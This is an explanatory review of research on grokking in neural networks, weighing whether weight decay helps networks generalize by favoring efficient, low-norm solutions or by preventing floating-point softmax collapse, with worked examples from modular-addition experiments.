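# Does weight decay enable grokking as a regularizer or as a numerical stabilizer?

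## Grokking, weight decay and the disagreement about its role

Grokking is a jump in a neural network's test accuracy long after its training accuracy has reached about 100%. For thousands of steps, the network gets its training examples right and almost all others wrong. Then, with no change to the data or the training procedure, it starts to get the others right too. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the effect in *Grokking*.

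Weight decay is a routine part of training that shrinks every weight of the network by a small fraction at each step, with its strength denoted by λ. In the standard experiments, a network trained with weight decay groks, while the same network without it usually does not, at least within the training time allowed. Researchers disagree about why. Some hold that weight decay acts as a regularizer, steering the network towards a solution that generalizes. Others hold that it acts mainly as a stabilizer, keeping the network's outputs from growing so large that rounding errors or vanishing gradients end learning before the network generalizes.

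### Addition modulo 113

Addition modulo 113 means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network on 30% of these pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the other 8,900 or so. Each number enters the network as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the number's own position and 0 everywhere else. This encoding makes 5 no more similar to 6 than to 90, so the network has to learn the structure of arithmetic from the answers alone. It outputs one score for each of the 113 possible answers, so random guessing is right less than 1% of the time.

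Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind language models, for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs) with λ = 1. Training accuracy reached 100% early on, but test accuracy stayed low because the network had memorized its 3,830 answers. After around 10,000 epochs, test accuracy rose to nearly 100% in all five runs from different random starts. When they analyzed the trained network, they found that it places the numbers around circles and adds them by rotation, a general rule that works just as well for pairs it has never seen.

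The delay depends on λ and on how much data the network gets. With 60% or more of the pairs, the network generalized at once, and with 10% or 20% it had still not generalized after 40,000 epochs. At λ = 0 it memorized the training pairs but did not generalize, and weaker decay meant slower grokking. The necessary strength varies with the task. For addition modulo 53, networks never generalized at λ = 1 but did at λ = 5. Other methods can also produce grokking. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, did so at two of the three rates tested, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights never did.

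### What the first experiments found

Power and colleagues, who first reported grokking, trained networks on small tables of operations, most of them modulo 97 and the rest on permutations of five objects. They compared a range of training recipes on the simplest permutation table, which composes two permutations, and weight decay made the largest difference. It more than halved the share of the table needed for training, compared with most of the alternatives. Decay towards the network's starting weights, instead of towards zero, also helped, but slightly less. They inferred that a preference for small weights explains only part of the benefit, which left open what else decay does.

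They also found that generalization took longer with less data. With 25 to 30% of the same permutation table for training, each percentage point less data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%, which compounds to five to eight times as long for five points less. Memorizing took between 1,000 and 10,000 steps throughout.

Still, weight decay was not strictly necessary for grokking. The paper's best-known graph shows a network trained on half of the pairs for division modulo 97. Training accuracy is close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half reaches that level only after nearly a million. Power and colleagues used weight decay with λ = 1 in most of their experiments, but they turned it off for this run to emphasize how late generalization can begin. Later summaries can omit that detail. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), for instance, describes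 weight decay as having "proved essential" in the original work.

Newer runs agree with the graph rather than the summary. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026), which reuses the original code for addition modulo 97, networks without decay overfit for a long time and then slowly generalized, while networks with λ = 1 or 2 generalized within 6,000 steps. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a tiny model trained on 80% of the addition table modulo 10 grokked in two runs out of ten at λ = 0, in nine out of ten at λ = 0.1, and in none at λ = 1, where the decay was too strong for it to learn. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) report more generally in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that some networks grok without any regularization when they have enough data, but that regularization becomes crucial as the training set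 shrinks, and any explanation of weight decay has to account for both findings.

### Logits, cross-entropy and weight norm

The network gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The answer with logit zₖ gets probability e^zₖ divided by the sum of e^zⱼ over all answers j. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, averaged over the training examples.

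One number captures how confident the network is on an example. The logit margin m is the logit of the correct class t minus the log-sum-exp of the other logits:

m = z_t − log Σ_{j≠t} e^{z_j}

The loss on that example is then log(1 + e^(−m)), which for large m is almost exactly e^(−m). (Some papers define the margin as the gap to the single largest rival logit. With 113 classes the two definitions differ by at most log 112, about 4.7.)

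The table shows an example with three classes, where the first is correct. The lower row comes from *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026), and the upper row is the same logits divided by nine.

| Logits | Probability of the correct class | Logit margin | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, −1) | 0.787 | 1.31 | 0.24 |
| (9, −9, −9) | 0.99999997 | 17.31 | 0.00000003 |

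The answer is the same in both rows, but the loss in the lower one is about eight million times smaller. So a network that already gets every training example right can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its logits, without changing any predictions. Prieto and colleagues call this naive loss minimization. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) points out that perfect training accuracy is compatible with any cross-entropy between zero and the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 4.73 for addition modulo 113. With weight decay, the loss can level off above zero instead of continuing to fall as it can without regularization.

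The weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared weights, directly affects the logits. In a network of L layers with no bias terms and ReLU units, which keep positive values and set negative ones to zero, multiplying every weight by c multiplies every logit by c^L. A two-layer network could therefore move from the upper row of the table to the lower one by tripling all its weights, which would also triple its weight norm. The norm and the logits tend to grow together in ordinary training, so a deliberate intervention is needed to tell which of them matters.

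### Why λ = 1 can be strong or weak

There is more than one way to put weight decay into training. A common one is an L2 penalty. Write θ for the weights, L(θ) for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Instead of L(θ) alone, training minimizes L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖², and a step of gradient descent becomes

θ ← θ − η(∇L(θ) + λθ) = (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L(θ)

where ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The right-hand side shows that for plain gradient descent the penalty and the shrinking are the same thing. Each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ and then follows the gradient downhill.

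Most of the grokking experiments above use a different optimizer, AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced. In its usual form the step is

θ ← θ − η(a/(√v + ε) + λθ)

Here a and v are running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and ε is a tiny constant, typically 10⁻⁸. The division cancels the size of the gradient, so a weight with a steady gradient of 0.1 and a weight with a steady gradient of 0.00001 both move by about η per step. The decay term λθ is not divided.

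For a weight of 0.1 with a steady gradient of one millionth and λ = 1, the decay term in gradient descent is 0.1, a hundred thousand times larger than the gradient, and the weight shrinks towards zero. AdamW divides the gradient by a running estimate of its magnitude, so the gradient term is about 1, ten times larger than the decay term, which is still 0.1. With the learning rate of 0.001 that Nanda and colleagues used, λ = 1 shrinks each weight by 0.1% per step, which is mild enough for the network to memorize first.

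In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) found that the best weight decay λ for addition modulo 97 was 0.001 for a multilayer perceptron (a plain stack of layers) trained by gradient descent with momentum, and 5 for a transformer trained with AdamW. The networks and learning rates also differed, so the optimizer alone does not account for the 5,000-fold gap. A λ of 0.002 already stopped the perceptron from fitting its training pairs, but would barely affect a transformer.

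A third version combines the L2 penalty with plain Adam. The term λθ is then added to the gradient before the division, so weights with large gradients get relatively little decay and weights with small gradients get more. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no choice of penalty strength makes this equivalent to decay outside the division. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks this way and found that it left about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer nearly unused. When they rescaled the decay term for each neuron without changing the gradients, the network spread its computation over almost all 256.

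Papers call all of these weight decay. Theoretical arguments, such as the one in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023), tend to treat weight decay as a term in the loss, which is exact only for plain gradient descent. An argument about which solution minimizes the loss plus the penalty may carry over to AdamW, but that needs to be checked.

### Numbers with a fixed count of digits

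Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed count of significant digits and an exponent that places the point. The common format fp32 keeps 24 binary digits, or roughly seven decimal digits. It can store a small number such as 0.00000003 accurately, because leading zeros don't count toward that limit. But adding this number to 1 in fp32 gives 1, because 1.00000003 needs nine digits and is rounded.

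Softmax performs this addition. Standard implementations first divide every exponential by the largest one, so for a confident, correct prediction with logit margin m, the denominator is 1 + e^(−m). For the logits (9, −9, −9) it is 1.00000003, which fp32 rounds to 1. Barron and colleagues show that standard libraries then return a loss of exactly zero and a gradient of exactly zero for the correct class. This failure, called softmax collapse, begins at a logit margin of about 16.6 in fp32, 5.5 in the coarser bf16 and 36.7 in the finer fp64.

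### Three things weight decay might do

Weight decay could help a network to grok in at least three ways, and a network could need more than one of them.

1. **It could choose among solutions that fit the data.** Many settings of the weights give 100% training accuracy, and only some of them generalize. Varma and colleagues argue that weight decay favors whichever internal mechanism produces large logits from a small weight norm, and that with enough training data this is the generalizing one. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, tell a related story about the weight norm itself, in which networks that start with large weights can fit the training set at a norm where test loss is still high.

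2. **It could prevent rounding errors.** Prieto and colleagues argue that without decay the logits grow until softmax collapse wipes out the gradients that learning needs. Weight decay holds the logits below that point, and the network goes on to find the general rule.

3. **It could keep logits and step sizes in a useful range, even on a computer that never rounded.** In the upper row of the table the gradient on the correct logit has size 0.21. In the lower row its exact value is 0.00000003, some seven million times smaller, and plain gradient descent would all but stop there. AdamW makes up for small gradients until they approach ε, but its steps have a roughly fixed length, and a step of fixed length turns a large set of weights less than a small one. Smaller weights ease both problems.

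Writers often treat keeping logits in range as part of preventing rounding errors. Prieto and colleagues say the "main roles" of weight decay are preventing floating-point errors and preventing naive loss minimization, and they treat the two as cause and effect within one account of numerical stability. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) instead treats softmax collapse as the extreme case of a broader problem of oversized logits, which can arise without rounding.

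Grouping the two problems is natural because growing logits lead to both, but the difference between them matters when interpreting the evidence. Higher precision removes the rounding but leaves the logits as large as before. If weight decay still sped up grokking after fixing the rounding, then rounding would not be the whole explanation. That result would not yet show that weight decay selects a solution, because the logits and effective step sizes would still differ between runs with and without decay.

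## The case that weight decay favors the more efficient circuit

Two networks can answer every training example correctly but need different amounts of weight norm to do it. Varma and colleagues built a theory of grokking on this difference. They define a circuit as an internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits, and they suppose that a network learning modular addition can contain two kinds. A memorizing circuit fits the training examples one by one, while a generalizing circuit applies a rule that also holds for new examples. The network's logits are the sum of the logits from the two circuits.

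According to the theory, three conditions together are enough for grokking:

1. A generalizing circuit exists that fits the training data as well as memorizing does.
2. The generalizing circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm.
3. The network learns the generalizing circuit more slowly.

Even after the model gets every training example right, the cross-entropy gradient keeps increasing the weights. This effect weakens as the logits grow, while weight decay shrinks larger weights more strongly. Training settles where the two balance, and they must balance for each circuit separately. An efficient circuit gains more logit per unit of added norm and has less norm for decay to act on at the same logits, so it settles at a larger size than an inefficient one.

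Early in training, the memorizing circuit produces nearly all of the logits because the network learns it first. As the generalizing circuit grows, it adds to the logits on the same training examples. This lowers the loss and weakens the gradient that was counteracting weight decay in the memorizing circuit, so the memorizing weights shrink. Varma and colleagues say that norm is "reallocated" from one circuit to the other, although this only means that some weights grow while others decay.

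### A worked example

To check that the three conditions are enough, Varma and colleagues built a toy model in which each circuit is a fixed lookup table. On a training pair, both tables give a logit of 1 to the correct answer and 0 to the other 112. On a test pair, the generalizing table still gives 1 to the correct answer, but the memorizing table gives 1 to a wrong answer. Training adjusts only two multipliers, w_G for the generalizing table and w_M for the memorizing table. The correct answer's logit on a training pair is therefore w_G + w_M.

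The model also needs a price for large logits. Varma and colleagues borrow it from a ReLU network of κ layers, where logits w times as large need w^(1/κ) times the norm. If the two circuits have norms P_G and P_M when their multipliers are 1, the weight decay penalty is

(λ/2)(w_G^(2/κ) P_G² + w_M^(2/κ) P_M²)

Suppose P_G = 1, P_M = 2, and the total logit is fixed at 10. Every split of the 10 gives the same training loss, so the preferred split depends only on the penalty. The table omits the common factor λ/2.

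| w_G | w_M | Penalty for κ = 1 (w_G² + 4w_M²) | Penalty for κ = 2 (w_G + 4w_M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| 5 | 5 | 125 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 80 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

For κ = 1, the penalty is smallest when the generalizing and memorizing circuits split the logit 4:1. Slightly more logit adds to the penalty at a rate of 2w_G through the generalizing circuit and 8w_M through the memorizing one, and these rates are equal when w_G = 4w_M. For κ = 2, the rates are always 1 and 4, so the generalizing circuit produces the whole logit. Varma and colleagues prove that, in general, each circuit's multiplier is proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)) when κ is below 2, and that the most efficient circuit produces the whole logit when κ is 2 or more.

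The decay strength λ multiplies both terms of the penalty, so it cancels out of the split and affects only the total logit. With κ = 1 and 113 possible answers, the loss and the penalty balance at a total logit of about 8.1 for λ = 0.005 and about 5.9 for λ = 0.05, and the split is 4:1 in both cases.

This gives the end point but doesn't explain the delay. To make one circuit slower to learn, Varma and colleagues wrote each multiplier as a product of two numbers. The gradient on each number is proportional to the other, so a product that starts with a tiny factor grows slowly at first. They started the generalizing circuit with a factor of 0.005 and the memorizing one with a factor of 1, and set κ to 1.2, for which the rule gives a final split of 8:1. The generalizing circuit did not grow noticeably until around step 2,500. It then displaced the memorizing circuit, the test loss fell late,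 and the total norm dropped. When they made the generalizing circuit require a norm of 4 instead of 1, it never grew. When both circuits started with the same factor, test loss fell at the same time as training loss.

Rounding plays no role in this result. A total logit of about 8, against 112 logits of zero, gives a logit margin of about 3.4, which is below the precision threshold even in bf16. The toy model therefore shows that weight decay can produce grokking solely by favoring the more efficient circuit. It doesn't show that this happens in real networks, because the toy model is built with two circuits that use separate weights, one more efficient than the other.

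### The two circuits in a trained network

For modular addition, the first assumption has good support in the rotation rule that Nanda and colleagues found. In that rule, the logit for each possible answer c to a + b is approximately a weighted sum of terms

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over a few whole numbers k, called key frequencies. Their main network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. One frequency alone would separate the answers poorly, since at k = 14 an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998. At k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the terms together leaves a clear peak only at the correct answer.

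This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues removed the key frequencies from the logits, the network did worse than chance. When they removed everything else, its loss dropped by 70%. The formula also makes it plausible that the rule is efficient, because the map from the last layer of neurons to the logits uses only about ten directions for all 12,769 pairs, a sine and a cosine for each frequency.

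Knowing the key frequencies let them follow the two circuits through training. They computed an *excluded loss*, the training loss after deleting the key frequencies from the logits, which shows how well the network does on memorization alone. They also computed a *restricted loss*, for which they deleted everything except the key frequencies. Training fell into three phases:

| Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss | Sum of squared weights |
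|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400: memorization | falls | high | high | – |
| 1,400–9,400: circuit formation | rises | starts to fall | flat | falls |
| 9,400–14,000: cleanup | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly | falls sharply |

For about 8,000 epochs, neither the training loss nor the test loss visibly changed, while the training predictions depended increasingly on the general rule. Test performance improved only in the cleanup phase, as expected from the toy model. On a test pair, the memorizing circuit supports a wrong answer, so the general rule has to outweigh it before accuracy can rise.

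Varma and colleagues found a similar order of events in a randomly chosen run. Training accuracy was perfect by step 200, when the weight norm was at its highest. By step 1,500 the generalizing circuit contributed more to the correct logit than the memorizing one, but the test loss began to fall only at step 3,500. Between steps 200 and 1,500 the logits from both circuits rose while the total norm fell, which does not fit a simple handover from one circuit to the other. The network was therefore also becoming more efficient in general, possibly by shedding weights that did nothing. The researchers' measure of the memorizing circuit is rough. Nobody has worked out how the network memorizes, so they counted whatever part of the logits the cosine formula does not account for.

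The run without weight decay is harder for the theory to explain. At λ = 0, Nanda and colleagues saw no rise in the excluded loss, which suggests that the generalizing circuit never formed. The efficiency argument explains why decay would strengthen such a circuit once it has begun to grow. It does much less to explain why the circuit would fail to start without decay, so other explanations, including stalled learning, remain possible.

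Sager and colleagues provide evidence on cleanup from networks trained with rules other than ordinary gradient descent. One of these rules, feedback alignment, sends errors backwards through fixed random weights instead of the network's own. Under this and several other rules, networks fitted the training set for modular addition but stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 epochs. Sager and colleagues attribute this to directions in weight space that do not affect the training outputs. Decay normally removes weight along these directions once the network has fitted the data, but an update that is not the gradient of a loss can keep putting weight back. Across nine configurations with three random starts each, the norm left in these directions at the end of training separated the runs that grokked from those that did not, without overlap. This is only a correlation, but it is what we would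 expect if grokking depends on decay removing weight that is not needed to fit the training data.

### Why memorizing comes first

The third condition, slower learning of the general rule, is the least explained. Varma and colleagues list its cause as an open question. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the parts of the generalizing circuit are of little use until they work together, so each part gets only a weak gradient at first.

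In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured how fast networks memorize and how fast they generalize. They trained small transformers of many widths on half of the pairs for modular division. To time memorization, they trained the same networks on equally large sets with random labels, which have no rule to find, and counted the epochs until training accuracy reached 99%. Small networks learned division faster than they memorized random labels, and they generalized without delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorize the whole training set. Larger networks memorized faster. A delay appeared in all ten random starts at roughly the network size where memorization became faster than generalization.

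The two curves did not cross exactly where the delay set in, and the time to generalize may include some time spent memorizing. But when Song and Ye extrapolated the curves, they predicted that no size of network would grok consistently for primes above about 168. The prediction held at 197 and 199, where none of the sizes they tried grokked consistently.

### The critical dataset size

To explain why a general rule should need less norm than memorizing, Varma and colleagues consider the effect of adding one example to the training set. A network has to change only if it gets the new example wrong, and fitting that example then takes extra norm. A memorizing circuit gets nearly every new example wrong, so it should become less efficient as the data grow, while a generalizing circuit gets every one right, so its efficiency should not depend on the amount of data.

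With only a handful of examples, memorizing must be more efficient than generalizing. Varma and colleagues call the larger number of examples at which the two circuits should be equally efficient the critical dataset size. In the toy model with κ = 1, adding examples amounts to raising P_M while P_G stays at 1. The generalizing circuit supplies 20% of the logit when P_M = 0.5, half when P_M = 1 and 80% when P_M = 2. A network should grok when its dataset is well above the critical size, and should go on memorizing however long it trains when its dataset is well below it.

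Since λ cancels from the split, the critical size should be the same for strong and weak decay, and λ should affect only how long grokking takes. The networks for addition modulo 53, which generalized at λ = 5 but not at λ = 1, seem to conflict with this. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a training set of only about 840 examples is easy to memorize, so decay must be stronger before it favors the general rule. But according to the efficiency theory, stronger decay cannot change which circuit it favors. The results could still fit the theory if the networks at λ = 1 would have generalized with more training. Close to the critical size, some of the networks that Varma and colleagues trained took more than ten million epochs, while Nanda and colleagues trained their main networks for 40,000.

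The theory also does not predict how the critical dataset size depends on network size, because a larger network could change the efficiency of both circuits. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) reports that the critical dataset size rises as language models grow.

### Measuring efficiency

Varma and colleagues tested four predictions, all using one-layer transformers trained with AdamW on addition modulo 113. The most direct test measured the efficiency of each circuit by itself.

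To study memorization, the researchers trained networks on random labels and attributed the entire weight norm to memorization. To study the general rule, they trained networks on large parts of the addition table and kept those in which the cosine formula accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. They varied λ, the random initialization and the number of training examples, and recorded the correct logit and the weight norm at the end of each run. As predicted, among networks with similar logits, the memorizing networks needed more norm when they had more examples to fit, while the generalizing networks needed the same norm regardless of the number of examples.

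However, generalizing networks with different random starts varied so much in efficiency that, across all runs, larger norms did not visibly go with larger logits. The relation appeared only among runs with the same random start and dataset size. At the extremes, some memorizing networks were more efficient than the generalizing ones.

Memorizing random labels is also an imperfect stand-in for memorizing real sums. In real addition, a + b and b + a have the same answer, so a network can use less norm by storing each such pair once. With random labels, the two orders normally get different answers. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) avoided this problem in its memorization experiments by giving (a, b) and (b, a) the same random label. The comparison by Varma and colleagues may therefore overstate the norm needed to memorize real sums, though this would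 not change the finding that the required norm rises with the amount of data.

### Ungrokking

The second and third predictions concern a network that has already generalized. If it continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, memorizing becomes more efficient, and the network should lose the general rule. Varma and colleagues named this *ungrokking*.

They trained networks on the full addition table until accuracy was 100%, then continued training on a small subset of it. This removed most of the old examples without adding any new or contradictory ones. Training accuracy stayed at 100%, but with small enough subsets, accuracy on the removed pairs fell to almost zero. The final accuracy changed sharply with subset size. In runs with subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs, intermediate sizes gave intermediate accuracy, for example about 70% with 800 to 1,000 pairs.

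The transition came at the same subset size for every strength of decay tested, and the curves overlapped almost perfectly. This was the third prediction and the most specific of the four. Since these networks were trained with AdamW, the finding that the transition does not depend on λ applies even when decay is not a term in the loss. Varma and colleagues repeated the test on nine other tasks from modular arithmetic and permutations. Many of the networks ungrokked, and in most tasks the transition again did not depend on λ.

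Ungrokking is strong evidence that weight decay does more than keep learning going. These networks moved from one solution with perfect training accuracy to another. A difference in norm penalty between the two solutions explains that move, but an account in which decay only keeps the logits small does not. The theory does not predict the move at λ = 0, where neither circuit is penalized.

A network can also lose generalization when its training set stays the same. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) continued training far past grokking and found a substantial drop in test accuracy in both a multilayer perceptron and a modular addition network. Weight decay made the drop smaller in the perceptron. The efficiency theory does not cover this case, because it explains a return to memorizing only by the removal of training data.

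### Semi-grokking

Near the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient. The network ends up either relying on one of them or mixing both and reaching only partial test accuracy. Varma and colleagues call it *semi-grokking* when this partial accuracy arrives after a delay. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that the theory predicted both ungrokking and semi-grokking, but Varma and colleagues write that semi-grokking does not strictly follow from it.

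Semi-grokking was hard to find because the time to grok rises steeply as the training set shrinks, and the critical size varies with the random initialization. Varma and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six of the 200 networks showed clear semi-grokking at the end, one of them settling at 83% test accuracy. Many others paused at partial accuracy for millions of epochs. In one run with 1,532 pairs, chosen as an illustration, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. The weight norm then dropped suddenly, and accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues guess that this network had found a more efficient generalizing circuit, and that many of the semi-grokked networks would also generalize fully with more training.

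Six runs out of 200 are modest support, and if that guess is right, some of the six had only paused. The mixtures are also hard to reconcile with the toy model. If κ is the number of layers, then in any network with two or more layers, all of the norm should go to one circuit. The transformers in these experiments multiply more than two weight matrices, and mixtures appeared anyway. The toy model's formula for how much norm larger logits require therefore describes real networks poorly, even if the ranking by efficiency is right.

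The results also differ between the two experiments. A network trained from a random start had about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, but networks that had already generalized had the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. If there were a single critical size, these figures should agree. Varma and colleagues conclude that the concept is "oversimplified", because the starting point and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds. On small datasets, the networks that had already generalized also reached a lower training loss than those started at random, so training can fail to reach a solution even when weight decay favors it.

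### Could rounding explain these results?

Softmax collapse could in principle have distorted all of these experiments, so the precision of the loss calculation matters. Neither paper names the number format, but the appendix by Nanda and colleagues gives a strong hint. They produced slingshots, which are sudden spikes in the loss during training, in a one-layer network by lowering the precision of the loss calculation, and they attribute this to many gradients rounding to zero. Their normal runs must therefore have used a more precise loss calculation, and many of those runs grokked without slingshots.

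The numerical precision mattered. The main network ended with a test loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a logit margin of about 15.2, and the average margin must be at least that high. Even with λ = 1, the more confident predictions could have crossed the fp32 threshold of 16.6 for softmax collapse, but in fp64 they would have been far from collapse.

Because most gradients are intact, rounding cannot explain why a network with weight decay moves from memorizing to the general rule. It could still explain why the run at λ = 0 never generalized, since without decay the logits can keep growing and might eventually pass even a high threshold. Nanda and colleagues give no margins for that run, so their results do not rule this out.

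Varma and colleagues give no comparable hint, but they report that most of their experiments had no slingshots. Ungrokking is also hard to explain by rounding. Gradients that round to zero can stop a network from learning, but they don't explain why it would replace a general rule with memorized answers, or why this would happen at the same dataset size whatever the value of λ.

### Grokking without weight decay

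Varma and colleagues say the theory's biggest limitation is that it relies on weight decay, since some networks grok without any. They conclude that the theory is incomplete but not wrong. Another factor, such as the implicit bias of gradient descent, may also favor the generalizing circuit, and the speed of the transition may depend on the sum of the two effects. Grokking would then slow down as λ falls but still occur at λ = 0.

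This reply is still a guess, and without it the theory would face a counterexample. Experiments could test it by measuring the time to grok as λ approaches zero. That time should grow without limit if decay is the only force, but if there is a second force, it should level off at the time that force needs on its own.

*When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) challenges this case more directly. Singh and colleagues trained a "teacher" network until it grokked addition and subtraction modulo 113, then trained a "student" network on arithmetic modulo 107 to match both the teacher's output probabilities and the correct answers. The student generalized from only 20% of the pairs, without weight decay and while its weight norm was rising. Networks without a teacher failed to generalize from that many pairs even after 30,000 epochs. Singh and colleagues say this refutes the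 idea that grokking depends on weight decay cleaning up the memorizing circuit.

Singh and colleagues showed that a network can learn a general rule while its norm grows, and with less data than the usual critical size. But that critical size applies to networks that learn from correct answers alone. A teacher's probabilities carry information about the rule that the answers do not, and they can lead the student to the generalizing circuit even when there is too little data for memorizing to require a large norm. When Singh and colleagues trained networks on 30% of the pairs without a teacher, those with weight decay grokked, and those without it had not grokked after 15,000 epochs.

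## The case that weight decay moves the network to a smaller weight norm

A simpler version of the regularizer view is based only on the weight norm of the whole network, not on circuits. Weight decay moves the network from one perfect fit to the training data to others with a smaller norm, and test accuracy improves along the way because fits with a small norm tend to generalize better.

### Training and test loss at each norm

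Liu and colleagues started this line of argument by training networks at fixed weight norms. They rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm constant, trained to convergence, and recorded the training and test losses. Training loss plotted against the norm is L-shaped, high at small norms and close to zero from some norm onwards. Test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point at a norm they call w_c. A network whose norm is well above w_c can therefore fit its training data perfectly and still do badly on new examples.

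Suppose training starts at a norm w₀ far above w_c. The network soon finds a fit near its starting point, where the gradient of the training loss almost vanishes. If decay is the only force left, the norm falls as w₀e^(−λt), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate, and it reaches w_c at

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c)/λ

Halving the weight decay λ doubles the delay before the network generalizes, and at λ = 0 the weight norm stays the same. A network whose weight norm starts below the critical value w_c should generalize promptly at any λ.

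One experiment trained a small network to imitate another on 100 examples. When the starting weights were half the usual size, the network generalized quickly at every weight decay strength λ. When they were twice the usual size, it failed to generalize without decay, and generalized late at λ = 0.03 and sooner at λ = 1. The time to reach 95% training accuracy did not depend on λ, but the time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to it.

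The same method produced grokking on ordinary data. Liu and colleagues cut the training set of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the network's starting weights. Test accuracy then rose long after the network had fitted the training images. A network trained on film reviews, with starting weights six times their usual size, fitted its training data within 100 steps and began to generalize at around step 1,000. These jumps were weaker than in modular arithmetic. A network that predicted a property of molecules grokked without weight decay when its starting weights were tripled, which Liu and colleagues attributed to some implicit regularization.

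Liu and colleagues do not explain why a good range of norms should exist. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that scaling all the weights of a ReLU network without biases only scales its logits, so any classifier that exists at one norm exists at every other. This objection has less force under squared loss, which Liu and colleagues used for the digits, because the outputs have to match target numbers. For classification in general, though, the explanation has to lie in which fits training reaches as the weight norm falls.

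### An example with two weights

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Muşat, 2025) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. A model predicts the sum x₁ + x₂ as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2. All weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit this example, but only (1, 1) gives the correct sum for every pair. Training starts at (−1, 1) with squared loss.

Both inputs are 1, so the loss gradient is the same for both weights. It changes their sum but not their difference. Only weight decay shrinks the difference, which falls as e^(−λt). The table gives the solution for λ = 0.01, with test loss averaged over inputs from a standard normal distribution.

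| Time t | w₁ | w₂ | Weight norm | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | −0.01 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 0.002 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0.00002 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 1.37 | 1.50 | 0.00002 | 0.27 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |

Without weight decay, the model would stop at (0, 2) and never learn to add. The starting weights are useless even though they have the same norm as the final ones. The weights (1, 1) are special because they have the smallest norm of any weights that fit the example.

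### The drift along the set of solutions

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that training takes this two-phase course for a broad class of losses. They study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent for infinitely small steps:

dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw

Here F is the training loss without the penalty. The argument lets λ approach zero and runs as follows.

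1. Over any fixed stretch of time, a small enough λ makes the decay term negligible, so the network follows the path it would take without decay. That path ends at a point where ∇F = 0, typically a perfect fit. In the example it is (0, 2).
2. To see what happens later, measure time in units of 1/λ, writing τ = λt. The equation becomes dw/dτ = −w − (1/λ)∇F(w). The factor 1/λ makes the loss term enormous as soon as w leaves the set of solutions, so w stays pinned to that set.
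3. Decay pulls the weights straight towards zero. The loss gradient cancels the part of this pull that would spoil the fit, and the part that runs along the set of solutions remains. The network therefore moves along the set in the direction that lowers its norm fastest.
4. The drift leads towards points where no small move along the set lowers the norm any further, to first order. If it converges to a strict local minimum of the norm, then networks with small enough λ end up close to that minimum.

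Muşat proves a closely related result and briefly explains why the network stays near a perfect fit. Gradient flow never increases the sum of the loss and the weight decay penalty, so after a network reaches zero loss, its loss can never exceed λ/2 times the squared norm it had when it reached zero loss.

Boursier and colleagues call their theorem a pure optimization result, and it doesn't involve test data. They separately observe that smaller norms often go with better generalization, and one of their experiments shows a possible reason. They hid half the entries of a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 and trained a product UVᵀ to reproduce the rest, with weight decay λ = 0.001. The product fitted the visible entries almost at once but got the hidden ones wrong. By time 10,000, or 10/λ, all but three of its singular values had decayed and it matched the true matrix. The smallest possible ‖U‖² + ‖V‖²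 for a given product is twice the sum of its singular values, so a small weight norm favors low-rank matrices like the true one.

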